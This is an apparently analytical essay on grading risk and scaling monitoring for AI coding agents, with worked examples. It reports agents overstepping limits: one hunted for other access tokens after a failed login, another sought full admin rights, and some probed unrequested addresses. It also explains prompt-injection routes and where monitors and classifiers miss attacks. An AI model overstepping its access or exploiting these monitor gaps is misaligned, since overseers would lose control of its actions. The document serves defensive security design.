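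Whether the team can undo an action often depends more on the state of the system than on the command. A deleted file is easy to recover if its latest version is in the repository's history, but is lost if it existed nowhere else. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends at startup that the agent be allowed to edit a folder that is under version control, but only read one that isn't. Claude Code's auto mode bases its limits partly on who created a resource. It lets the agent delete the exact jobs it started earlier in the session, but by default blocks it from deleting a database or similar resource that it didn't create and the user didn't name.

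The number of people affected can also turn an ordinary command into a serious one. Stopping one of its own processes is routine for an agent, but Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) on a shared cluster. The agent had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.

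### Two rules for dangerous combinations

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, it allows an agent no more than two of three properties within a session:

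- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in a single session must not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The two rules differ mainly in the kinds of harm they cover. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, says that his trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes Meta's inclusion of actions that change state. The table applies both rules to four invented agents.

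| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads public issues and private code, and can contact any address | Complete | A, B and C |
| Reads public issues and can restart production servers, but has no private data | Incomplete | A, B and C |
| Fetches web pages from a sandbox that holds nothing private | Incomplete | A and C |
| Reads only the team's own files and can change production | Incomplete | B and C |

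An injection could make the second agent take a service down without stealing anything. The trifecta would not identify this risk, but the Rule of Two would require supervision.

A lot of coding work needs all three properties. To fix a bug that a stranger reported in a company's product, an agent has to read the report, read private code and submit a change. Meta's coding example avoids combining all three by removing untrusted input. A filter checks who wrote each source before the agent reads it. By default, this agent couldn't read the stranger's report, though people can readmit sources that the filter wrongly excluded. Because the filter checks only the author, it could also pass an injection that a colleague had copied into an internal ticket.

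When an agent has all three properties, the rule's protection depends on the quality of the supervision. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly, as most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study seem to have done. Meta doesn't specify what error rate an automatic reviewer can have and still count as reliable.

Some at Anthropic think its reviewer is already good enough. Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company should have titled its August results for auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta". In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison says he would like to believe this but isn't convinced. He has long argued that 99% is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%, and that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the trifecta's three conditions.

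Willison considers external communication the easiest of the three to remove without making the agent much less useful. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests. An injection can still reach the model and distort its answer, but the limits don't depend on a model's judgement. Willison also records products where researchers bypassed the list of allowed destinations, so that list needs to be chosen carefully.

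An agent with only two of Meta's properties can still do harm. One that reads issues filed by strangers and can publish a public package may have no access to private data, yet an injection could lead it to ship harmful code to everyone who installs the package. The rule covers this case only if the team counts the package as a sensitive system, and by that standard almost any repository that other people depend on is sensitive. An agent that can neither change nor send anything can still give its user a false report. Meta leaves lower-consequence outcomes like this outside the rule's scope, along with the agent's own mistakes and excessive privileges.

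Both rules also treat each condition as present or absent. An agent that can read one test password and an agent that can read every customer's address both count as having access to private data. The rules therefore help a team detect a dangerous combination, but the team still needs the six factors to judge how bad the outcome could be.

### How Claude Code and Codex sort actions

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions mainly by kind, while Codex first checks whether an action stays inside the sandbox. The table compares auto mode with Codex's default sandbox and Auto-review.

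| Action | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Runs without review | Runs without review |
| Edit a source file in the project | Runs without review | Runs without review |
| Run local tests | Classifier, unless a narrow rule allows it | Runs in the sandbox without review |
| Push to the project's repository | Classifier, which normally allows it | Reviewer, because it needs the network |
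| Send a password to an unknown server | Classifier, which never approves it | Reviewer, whose policy is to block it |

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes two kinds of denial rule for the auto mode classifier. Hard denials, such as the one for exfiltration, block an action whatever the user says. A specific request from the user or a written exception can override soft denials, such as the one for force-pushes.

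Which actions are "never approved" still depends on the settings. Adding a server to the list of trusted destinations can allow an upload that was previously forbidden. If a team writes its own list of hard denials without including a marker for the defaults, it deletes the built-in rule against exfiltration.

Codex's reviewer sorts requests into four risk levels. According to OpenAI, low- and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them, high-risk ones also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical ones. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox, for instance by adding one scratch folder or allowing one exact test command, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

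Neither product treats reading as a major risk. That makes sense because reading changes nothing, but it overlooks the text the agent is exposed to. In its own deployment, OpenAI lets Codex view pull requests and read the logs of running services outside the sandbox without approval. Both can contain text written by strangers, so the agent's next action may deserve a higher risk grade even though the reading itself is low-risk.

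### Limits that hold and limits that only advise

A grade should reflect what the agent is able to do, regardless of what it has been asked to avoid. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls an instruction in a project file a preference, a permission rule a control, and a sandbox an operating-system boundary. The only restriction users cannot remove is a policy that the organisation manages centrally. Anthropic similarly says that text in a prompt or rules file influences what Claude tries to do, while Claude Code itself enforces the permission rules. An agent with production access is therefore still high-risk even if its rules file tells it to leave production alone.

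In auto mode, developers can't delete the company's soft denials, but they can add exceptions that override them. According to Anthropic, they can't override a deny rule in the centrally managed settings this way. Claude Code ignores auto mode settings stored in the project folder, because a hostile repository could otherwise include its own exceptions.

Soldani maps his recommended controls to official frameworks, including two from NIST, the American standards institute (the AI Risk Management Framework and its zero-trust guidance), and the Australian cyber agency's Essential Eight. The mapping can help a company show auditors where a permission rule or sandbox fits into its existing security programme. But it is Soldani's own interpretation, so it doesn't mean that either agency has endorsed a particular setting for coding agents.

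### Are edits inside a project low-risk?

Anthropic lets Claude Code edit project files without review because developers can inspect the changes through version control. Version control is a good reason to consider most edits reversible, but an edit can still do harm if someone runs the file before anyone reads the change.

Suppose an agent changes a workflow file so that the build server will send its deployment password to a new address. The edit itself leaks nothing, and one command would reverse it. But if the agent pushes the file and the server runs it, the password is leaked, and restoring the old file won't undo the leak. The agent doesn't need access to the password, because the build server already has it.

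Claude Code has two safeguards for this situation. Writes to certain protected paths, including the folder that stores the repository's history, go to the classifier even if another rule would allow them. The classifier also checks changes when the agent commits or pushes them. Anthropic instructs it to block a change that would send secrets outside the repository when it runs, or that would make a deployment expose more than before. The check applies on every branch, even if the push wouldn't start the build. Permission to push doesn't approve such a change; the user has to name what it will do when it runs.

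The check at the push matters because auto mode normally lets the agent push to any branch of the project's repository, including the main one. But the classifier separately evaluates pushes to branches whose names suggest deployment, such as "production". Before version 2.1.211, the default permission was narrower.

Codex makes the repository's history folder and two folders of agent settings read-only. Committing writes to the history folder, so an agent has to ask before it can commit. Build scripts and workflow files remain editable. A team can protect more files. For example, a sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes the folder that defines the development environment read-only and denies access to files that usually hold passwords.

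These safeguards work less well for code that runs on the developer's own machine before a commit. Auto mode's classifier can check a script the agent wrote, but for a script already in the repository, it may have only the command that starts it. Zhu and colleagues' tests showed that such code can steal data when an agent runs it. Codex's default sandbox blocks network access, which prevents a direct upload, but it doesn't stop a script from damaging files the agent is allowed to edit.

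AmPermBench showed that file edits can also be dangerous without any code running. So a team should grade an edit by who or what will use the file, and with which permissions. Correcting a spelling mistake in a guide is low-risk. A change to ordinary source code is usually medium-risk if a person reviews it before release. An edit to a build script that runs automatically with production passwords should get the same grade as direct access to those passwords.

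### Four kinds of data

| Data | What a leak can cause | What the team can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | Nothing new, since anyone can already read it | Nothing needed |
| Private code | Competitors copy it, and attackers search it for weaknesses | Fix the weaknesses, but not recall the copies |
| Personal data | Fraud or embarrassment for people who never used the agent | Warn them, but not recall the copies |
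| Credentials | Someone uses every system the password or key opens | Replace the credential, then repair whatever the intruder did |

These kinds of data are hard to rank. A stolen key can be worse than a stolen customer list if it opens the database that holds the list, but the team can revoke the key within minutes. A key to an empty test account is worth very little. Willison therefore advises giving coding agents credentials only for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. This reduces the harm from a leak even if the injection goes undetected.

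Agents often need credentials, so a complete ban on using them isn't practical. By default, auto mode lets the agent read a project's password file and send a password to the service it belongs to. Auto mode blocks the agent from printing a live password into the conversation or a file, where more people and programs could read it.

Personal data has a stricter rule than private code. The agent may include a customer's email address or account number in an issue or pull request only if the user has named both the details and the recipient, even if the repository is private. Someone who is allowed to read a company's code doesn't necessarily have a reason to read its customers' data.

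Commit messages and comments can also leak sensitive information. For a public or untrusted repository, Anthropic tells the classifier to check them for internal file paths, project code names and details of the company's servers. An attacker could use these details to plan an intrusion, even though they aren't secrets in the usual sense.

Sensitive data is hard to recognise from its content, so auto mode also relies on location. A company can list the databases and folders that hold sensitive material, along with the people who may receive it. Until the company names its sensitive servers, the classifier guesses broadly, for example by treating any server with "prod" in its name as sensitive. That rule would miss a database labelled "test" that contains real customers' records.

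Naming the real targets fixes this, but an incomplete list can weaken protection. According to Anthropic, the named targets replace the guess instead of adding to it. If a company has two production servers and lists only one, the other may lose the protection it had because of its name.

### One push, two destinations

Suppose an agent has prepared a commit containing new pricing code for a company's private product, a test file with customers' email addresses from a data export, and a settings file with a live key. The user asked only for the pricing code and a test. The table shows how auto mode's default rules apply to each item.

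| Item | Push to the product's private repository | Push to a public repository |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing code | Allowed, because it belongs there | Blocked as confidential material from another project |
| Customers' email addresses | Blocked, because the user didn't name them | Blocked |
| Live key | Blocked | Blocked |

The commit is identical in both cases, and the two commands may differ only in the nickname for the destination. A reviewer that doesn't know which destination the nickname refers to can't tell routine work from a leak of the pricing code by reading the command.

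The key and the email addresses still don't belong in the private repository. Everyone with access to the code could read them, automated tools could copy them, and they would remain in the repository's history after someone deleted the files. If the company later made the repository public without cleaning that history, the key and the addresses would become public too.

This is why Anthropic gives the classifier information about the destination. If a repository's visibility is unclear, the classifier generally assumes it is private and doesn't block a push for that reason alone. This prevents many false alarms on companies' own servers, but it could let confidential code be pushed to a public repository. A team that works on both public and private projects should state in the settings which is which.

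Auto mode also prevents private repository content from reaching any public page. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, the agent had legitimate access to the private repositories and permission to open pull requests. It leaked private material by putting it in a public pull request, which a rule that checked only the content or only the destination could easily miss.

### Why the grade has to rise during a session

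A grade set at the start of a task can be out of date a few steps later. In this invented session, a user asks an agent to update the installation guide in a private repository.

| What happens | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Ability to change or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the team's guide and code | None | Private code | Edit files and push them |
| It opens a public issue about a failed installation | A stranger's text | Private code | Edit files and push them |
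| It finds a production key in an old script | A stranger's text | Private code and production | Anything the key permits |

Opening the issue gives the agent all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, although its permissions haven't changed. Finding the key doesn't change the result under that rule, because the agent already has all three. But an injection could now damage the live service as well as leak code, so the grade should rise again.

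The grade shouldn't drop when the agent closes the issue, because the issue's text stays in the agent's context. Starting a new session removes the text from the context, but not from anything the agent wrote during the old session. If the agent copied the stranger's instruction into a rules file, the new session would load it as one of the team's own rules.

Meta suggests that an agent can also switch permissions during a session, provided the switch goes only one way. For example, an agent could research a problem on the internet without access to company systems, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it gains that access. The order matters because a single step with both would be enough for a leak. If the agent has already read untrusted pages, it should also lose the ability to change anything important, because an injected instruction can make it delete internal data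 without contacting anyone outside.

Agents sometimes acquire credentials without an attacker prompting them. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent whose login failed began searching settings and files for other access tokens. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to obtain a role with full administrative control. Auto mode's rules call for blocking both actions, which keeps the task's risk grade from rising without the user's knowledge.

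Codex's cloud version prevents some of this by removing the secrets configured for a task before the agent starts work, so the agent can't find them. By default, it also turns off network access at that point. The setup stage still needs care because the secrets are available then, and code from outside packages may run.

In Claude Code, auto mode's classifier treats a remote repository as untrusted if the agent adds or redirects it during the session. Claude Code also asks the user the first time the agent's file tools try to read outside the working folder, unless the session is running unattended. But auto mode still checks actions in the same order after the agent reads an issue written by a stranger.

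A team could add the missing step with ordinary software, using a much coarser version of FIDES' labels. The program that runs the agent could track which tool returned each text, mark the session as exposed after the first public issue or web page, and then withdraw network access or require approval for pushes. However, many coding sessions would become exposed within minutes, because agents routinely look things up online. To keep the restrictions bearable, the team could have something like FIDES' quarantined model read the outside text and pass on only fixed facts, such as a version number or an error code.

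## Matching the amount of monitoring to the risk

A risk grade is useful only if it changes what the monitors do. The more harm a missed attack would do compared with a wrong block, the more readily a monitor should block.

### When to block

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is part of an attack, C the cost of blocking a harmless action, and L the loss if an attack goes ahead. Blocking costs C if the action was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Allowing costs L if the action was an attack, so its expected cost is pL. Blocking is cheaper when pL exceeds (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

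p > C ÷ (C + L)

The figures below are illustrative. C is $1, or about a minute of a developer's time at $60 an hour.

| Loss from a missed attack | Block if the probability of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10 | 9% |
| $100 | 1% |
| $10,000 | 0.01% |
| $100,000 | 0.001% |

An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an attack should go ahead if it can do at most $100 of damage, but not if it could leak $100,000 worth of data. The threshold, meaning the probability of attack above which an action should be blocked, depends only on the ratio of the cost of a wrong block to the loss from an attack. If a wrong block stalls an overnight job until morning and costs $50, the threshold for a $100 loss rises from 1% to 33%.

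Asking a person to approve an action takes a minute whether or not the action is an attack, and it helps only if the person recognises the attack. If reviewers refuse a share h of attacks, asking is better than allowing the action when p exceeds C ÷ (hL). For a $100 loss, the threshold is 1.1% if reviewers refuse 90% of attacks, and 7.4% if they refuse 13.6%, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study did.

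### Probabilities too small to check

The rule needs a probability, but many monitors produce only a score. In *SafeHarness* (2026), a model classifies each tool call as safe, uncertain or unsafe, and the program converts the answer to 0.15, 0.55 or 0.85. If 0.15 were the actual probability of an attack, the rule would block every "safe" action that could do more than about $6 of damage. Such scores can rank actions by how suspicious they are, but they don't measure how likely an attack is.

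Turning a score into a probability requires counting real cases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than a share p of the actions with a given score are attacks, a team needs n independent actions with that score and no attacks among them, where:

n ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − p)

For a threshold of 1%, n is about 300. For 0.001%, n is about 300,000, and somebody has to confirm that all of them were harmless.

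*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate how many harmless cases a team needs to guarantee a given false-alarm rate. Guaranteeing a 5% rate takes 59 cases. One of the paper's four test settings had only 23, too few to guarantee even 10%.

Having enough cases doesn't solve the problem if real traffic differs from them. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new data. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an injected goal. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats this result as under-supported, but the errors are already large at target rates thousands of times higher than 0.001%.

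The probability also depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of attacks and approves nearly all harmless actions. If one action in 10,000 is an attack, an approved action has a 0.0007% chance of being one, just below the threshold for a $100,000 loss. If one in 1,000 is an attack, the chance is 0.007%, and the team should block the action despite the reviewer's approval. No team knows its attack rate that precisely, and the rate can jump when an attacker targets the team.

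A team should therefore decide in advance to forbid the most serious actions, withhold the permissions they require, or have a person decide whether to allow them. The first two options work without an estimate of p. A person still has to use judgement, but can check facts that aren't available to the monitor, for example by phoning the colleague who supposedly asked for the export.

### How much a monitor can offset

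The expected loss from injections is the probability that one misleads the agent, multiplied by the monitor's miss rate and the loss L. A monitor that misses 7% of attacks, as auto mode's classifier did after Apollo Research's exercise, reduces the expected loss about 14-fold (1 ÷ 0.07).

Suppose a team moves an agent from a task with $100 at stake to one with $100,000 at stake and adds this monitor. The stakes rise 1,000-fold, but the monitor reduces the expected loss only 14-fold, so the expected loss is still about 70 times what it was. To keep the expected loss unchanged, the monitor would have to miss only 0.1% of attacks. Two such monitors would reduce the loss only about 200-fold, even if their errors were independent. The 14-fold reduction is a best case, since the monitor may miss more than 7% of the injections that mislead an agent.

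Withholding a permission reduces L directly. An agent that receives a database of invented customers can't leak real customers' data, even if an attacker misleads it. A tested backup reduces L for deletions, but not for leaks. For high-stakes work, a team should therefore cut permissions before it adjusts the monitors.

### What a team can turn up

| Setting | Turning it up means | Cost or delay |
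|---|---|---|
| Screening threshold | Flagging more tool outputs for the second check | About a second per flagged output |
| Share of actions reviewed | Reviewing local commands and edits as well as network requests | Another model call for each action |
| Strength of the reviewer | A better model or a more useful transcript | From under $1 to almost $18 per 1,000 actions |
| Attribution checks | Tracing more actions to the text that caused them | 64,000–71,000 tokens per action with PAA |
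| Human decisions | Asking a person about more actions | Minutes of waiting, and attention that runs out |
| Sessions read afterwards | Reading a larger share of the logs | Reviewers' time, but no delay for the agent |

The prices for reviewers come from *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026). Eight models judged 4,897 tool calls by agents doing penetration tests, which are break-ins that a client orders to test its own security. Five professional testers had labelled each call, and 7.7% of the calls went beyond the client's limits. The study covers overstepping, not injections. The table shows four of the 40 combinations of model and transcript.

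| Reviewer | What it reads besides the policy and the proposed call | Oversteps caught | Calls flagged | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | User's request | 80% | 15.9% | $0.77 |
| GLM-5.2 | Request and earlier tool calls | 87% | 13.3% | $3.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | User's request | 94% | 18.8% | $4.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full transcript | 84% | 13.9% | $17.64 |

Caldwell and colleagues recommend the GLM-5.2 set-up when cost matters and Opus 4.8 with only the request when a miss would be unacceptable. Per 1,000 calls, switching from the GLM-5.2 set-up to Opus 4.8 adds $0.98 in model fees and about 49 false alarms, and catches about five more oversteps. If each false alarm costs $1, the switch saves money when an overstep costs more than about $9. If only one call in 1,000 were an overstep and the error rates stayed the same, the break-even cost would be about $770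 per overstep.

Spending more on review didn't always improve it. With the full transcript, Opus 4.8 cost four times as much as with the request alone and caught fewer oversteps. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted, but in ScopeJudge the cheaper GLM-5.2 had the best overall balance. Including the user's request made by far the largest difference. Without it, seven of the eight models caught almost no oversteps. These results come from single runs, and the professionals disagreed on 11.9% of the calls.

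Reviewing every action also takes time. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) points out that a long task can involve hundreds of tool calls in a row, and its guard instead reviews the whole run once, just before the final reply. This review comes too late to stop any command in the run, but it suits a task whose only product is the reply.

*SafeHarness* runs attribution only when the first judge returns "uncertain". If attribution finds an injection, the program blocks the call and rolls the agent back to its last checkpoint. But attribution never runs on an attack that the first judge labels safe, and the extra refund could easily have been such an attack. For payments and other actions that a team can't undo, it makes sense to run attribution every time.

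### The price of the strictest setting

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, measured what a system gains and loses when an operator turns its checks all the way up. Parallax passes a proposed action through up to four checks:

1. Fixed rules allow or deny clear cases in less than a millisecond.
2. A pattern matcher and a small text classifier examine the rest, with a median delay of 1.9 seconds. Fokou blames most of that on how the program loads the classifier.
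3. A separate language model judges the unclear cases in about 2.1 seconds. By default, it handles at most 100 a day.
4. A person decides what the model can't. If nobody answers within five minutes, the system denies the request.

Fokou fed 280 harmful tool calls and 50 legitimate ones directly into these checks, as if an attacker already controlled the agent.

| Setting | Attacks stopped | Legitimate actions blocked |
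|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

The default setting skips the text classifier for seven kinds of action, including writing files and sending email, and sends them to the language model instead. Fokou had trained the classifier on injected text rather than on tool calls, so it misclassified ordinary file contents and messages as attacks, causing 14 of the 18 wrong blocks. The language model caused the other four, on commands it also checks under the default setting, so some could recur there. The test included only 50 legitimate actions, so the default's true false-positive rate could be as high as about 6%. Fokou also added rules after early tests exposed gaps, so both settings would probably be less effective against new attacks.

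The blocking rule shows how costly a missed attack must be to justify the three extra catches. The strictest setting stops about one more of every 100 attacks and blocks 36 more of every 100 legitimate actions. If one proposed action in 10,000 is an attack and a wrong block costs $1, the strictest setting is worth using only if a missed attack costs more than about $336,000. If one in 100 is an attack, the figure falls to about $3,300. Fokou also warns that users who are often wrongly blocked will want to turn the protection off.

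The daily cap of 100 model reviews controls spending, but the team has to plan for cases beyond it. The rules and classifiers settled only 206 of the 280 attacks, and the model settled 73, which weakens Fokou's argument that the rules and classifiers are safe enough alone. For high-risk work, holding the action until a person can review it is the better fallback.

Parallax's model also receives only the action, without the user's request or the conversation. This makes the model harder to mislead, but Caldwell and colleagues' results suggest it would miss many actions that are wrong only because the user didn't ask for them.

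### Limits that follow the task

In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a design for coding agents with adjustable autonomy, developers wanted strict control over some files and actions and much lighter control over others. Their preferences also changed with the task, its risk and the stage of the work.

*FinHarness* (2026) adjusts the scrutiny for each action by a financial agent. It scores each tool call's permission level from 0.10 to 0.80, and separately scores warning signs such as a dangerous parameter (0.85) or an unusual argument. It then uses the highest score, so a low permission score doesn't offset a dangerous parameter.

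A check on single actions can miss harm that builds up. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, give the example of an injected log entry that gets an agent to restart a service again and again. The agent is allowed to restart it, but repeated restarts keep the service offline. RATION therefore tracks the whole run:

1. Before the task starts, a model extracts any limits in the user's request, such as who may receive an email or how many the agent may send.
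2. The model also assigns the request to a category of past tasks. Logs of those tasks supply a list of permitted tools and normal ranges for three counts: all tool calls, calls that write or execute something, and tokens.
3. Ordinary software blocks any call that breaks a stated limit or uses an unlisted tool.
4. If a count exceeds the 95th percentile of past runs, the software holds the call and tells the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half, so that it doesn't interrupt the agent at every step.

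Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences on four benchmarks. None of the others had both a lower attack success rate than RATION and a higher rate of tasks completed under attack.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with RATION | Tasks completed under attack, without and with RATION |
|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% and 16.5% | 65.7% and 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% and 1.4% | 55.1% and 57.3% |
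| AgentDojo | 62.5% and 0.0% | 58.2% and 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% and 0.0% | 47.5% and 59.0% |

The limits from the user's request accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. On AgentDyn, they alone reduced the attack success rate to 9.1%. Adding the tool list lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the counts lowered it to 1.4%, but the counts also reduced the share of tasks completed by about six percentage points. In DTap's telecoms tasks, the counts stopped no further attacks. RATION used only a third more tokens there than an agent with no defence, because it needs a model just at the start.

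RATION also helped when there was no attacker. When a requested web page was missing, agents with RATION never overstepped, while undefended agents did so in 83.3% of runs, for example by probing addresses the user hadn't mentioned.

But RATION's thresholds measure how unusual a run is, not how much damage it could do, so a single call that leaks a customer list can stay well within the normal counts. The thresholds aren't firm caps either, since three interventions raise one to almost 3.4 times its original value. A team would need to add limits based on potential damage, such as a maximum number of customer records per session. RATION also needs logs of similar tasks, and it permits every tool when a request fits no known category. Attacks tuned to RATION succeeded in 12–16% of telecoms cases before Du and colleagues added a safeguard that cut the rate to 1.2%.

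### A budget for human attention

Sending more decisions to human reviewers can make an agent less safe if the reviewers get tired. Turan (2026) explores this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 hand-labelled actions, most of them ambiguous or deliberately deceptive. Missing one of the worst actions counted 50 times as much as a false alarm, which puts the blocking threshold at about 2%. The model that scored the actions wasn't accurate enough for that threshold, and avoiding every miss meant flagging nearly every safe action.

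Turan then simulated a person reviewing the alarms. The reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When all the actions went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when 64% of the actions went to the reviewer.

The simulation involved no real people, and its result follows largely from the fatigue that Turan assumed. The 64% isn't a target for ordinary work either, because two thirds of the actions needed checking. The simulation does show that routine requests use up attention that a reviewer may need later for a dangerous one, and Turan notes that attackers can exploit this. A team should therefore decide how many requests a person can review properly in a day and reserve those reviews for the actions that could cause the largest losses.

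The next three examples apply the points above to tasks with different levels of risk. The tasks and their dollar figures are invented, and nobody has tested the recommended settings together.

### Explaining a private repository offline

A new employee asks an agent how a private repository handles payments. The agent only has to read code and write a reply, so the team removes its network connection, its write access, and any passwords stored in the folder. Code that someone copied from elsewhere could still contain an injection, but it could do little more than distort the answer. If a distorted answer wastes $100 of the employee's time, the blocking threshold is 1%.

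Live review would be a waste here because there is no harmful action to catch. Checking 200 file reads with GLM-5.2 would cost about 64 cents and, at two seconds each, delay the answer by nearly seven minutes. A single check of the final reply, as in *AgentDoG 1.5*, is enough. It should look for links and suggested commands, because these could lead the employee to take harmful actions that the agent can't. Kale and Vishwanath mention a case where Slack's AI leaked private messages through a link it showed the user. The chat window should therefore not load outside images or links automatically.

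The employee decides whether to trust the explanation and can compare it with the code. Explaining code doesn't require writing files or using the network, so the sandbox refuses any attempt to do either, and a third attempt ends the session. If the employee later wants the agent to look something up online, the agent should do so in a new session without the private code.

### Fixing a bug from a public issue

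A stranger reports a crash in a company's public project, and a maintainer asks an agent to fix it. The agent has network access and a write token that also gives access to the company's private repositories. The task has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, and a leak could cost $100,000.

The team first replaces the token with one that works only for this project and can push to one new branch, but can't merge changes or edit workflow files. The program around the agent holds the token, so commands the agent runs can't read it. The team also limits network access to the code host and one package registry. The worst likely outcome is now a bad change on an unmerged branch, costing perhaps $1,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, compared with 14-fold from the monitor, and it raises the blocking threshold from 0.001% to 0.1%.

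The session then runs as follows:

1. An input screen with a low threshold checks the issue and every page the agent fetches. A second model checks whatever the screen flags.
2. The agent edits and tests the code in a sandbox without network access, so hostile code in the tests has nowhere to send data.
3. An action reviewer checks each request to leave the sandbox against the maintainer's request. Ordinary software enforces fixed limits: one branch, one pull request and no new package sources.
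4. An attribution check covers the push, the pull request and any new dependency. With three such actions, PAA would use about 200,000 tokens.
5. A maintainer reads the diff and decides whether to merge it.

The session should stop if the agent tries to open another repository or contact an unlisted address, or if the reviewer denies three requests in a row. The maintainer then reads the issue and the log before anyone starts again. One suspicious passage in the issue shouldn't end the session, because bug reports often contain commands. The team can read a tenth of the sessions that finish normally.

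### Migrating a customer database

A company wants to move its customer records into a new database layout, and an agent with production credentials could do the whole job. A leak or botched deletion could cost $1 million, which puts the blocking threshold at 0.0001%. No monitor can estimate probabilities that small, so the safest design doesn't give the agent the credentials.

The agent works on a copy of the database's structure filled with invented records. It writes the migration script, a script that reverses the change, and a list of checks such as row counts before and after. It has no web access and doesn't read public issues. Using invented records also removes a less obvious source of untrusted content, since customers could put injected instructions in the names, addresses and comments they write.

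This protects the real data during the agent's session, but the script still has to run in production. Fokou acknowledges that Parallax checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. The database's owner and a second engineer therefore have to read the script itself before approving the migration. They do so after a rehearsal on a restored backup, in an environment with no outside connection. An ordinary deployment program then compares fingerprints to confirm that the script is exactly the version they approved, and runs it.

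Automatic monitors still help the two people, who make the final decision. An action reviewer checks the agent's commands on the copy, and an attribution check looks for any part of the script that came from something other than the request and the database's design. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and this work warrants that care. The two people also have only two decisions to make, one before the rehearsal and one before the real run, so fatigue is unlikely to matter.

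The deployment program stops if a row count is wrong, if the script touches a table that isn't on the list, or if anything tries to connect to an outside address. An approval that doesn't arrive in time counts as a refusal. The owner then has to decide quickly whether to run the reversing script or restore the backup, because restoring the backup erases any orders customers have placed since the migration began.

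| | Explain a private repository | Fix a bug from a public issue | Migrate a customer database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions to remove first | Network, write access, stored passwords | Access to other repositories, merging, open network | Production credentials, real records, web access |
| Worst likely result afterwards | A misleading answer | A bad change on an unmerged branch | A harmful script that gets past two readers |
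| Input screen | None | Low threshold, with a second check | On any outside text the team has to supply |
| Action reviewer | None; one check of the reply | Every request to leave the sandbox | Every command on the copy |
| Attribution check | None | Push, pull request, new dependencies | The whole script |
| Who decides | The employee who asked | A maintainer, before merging | The database's owner and a second engineer |
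| What stops the session | A third attempt to write or use the network | Another repository, an unlisted address, three denials in a row | A wrong row count, an unlisted table, an outside connection, a missing approval |
| Sessions read afterwards | 1% | 10%, and all that stopped early | All |
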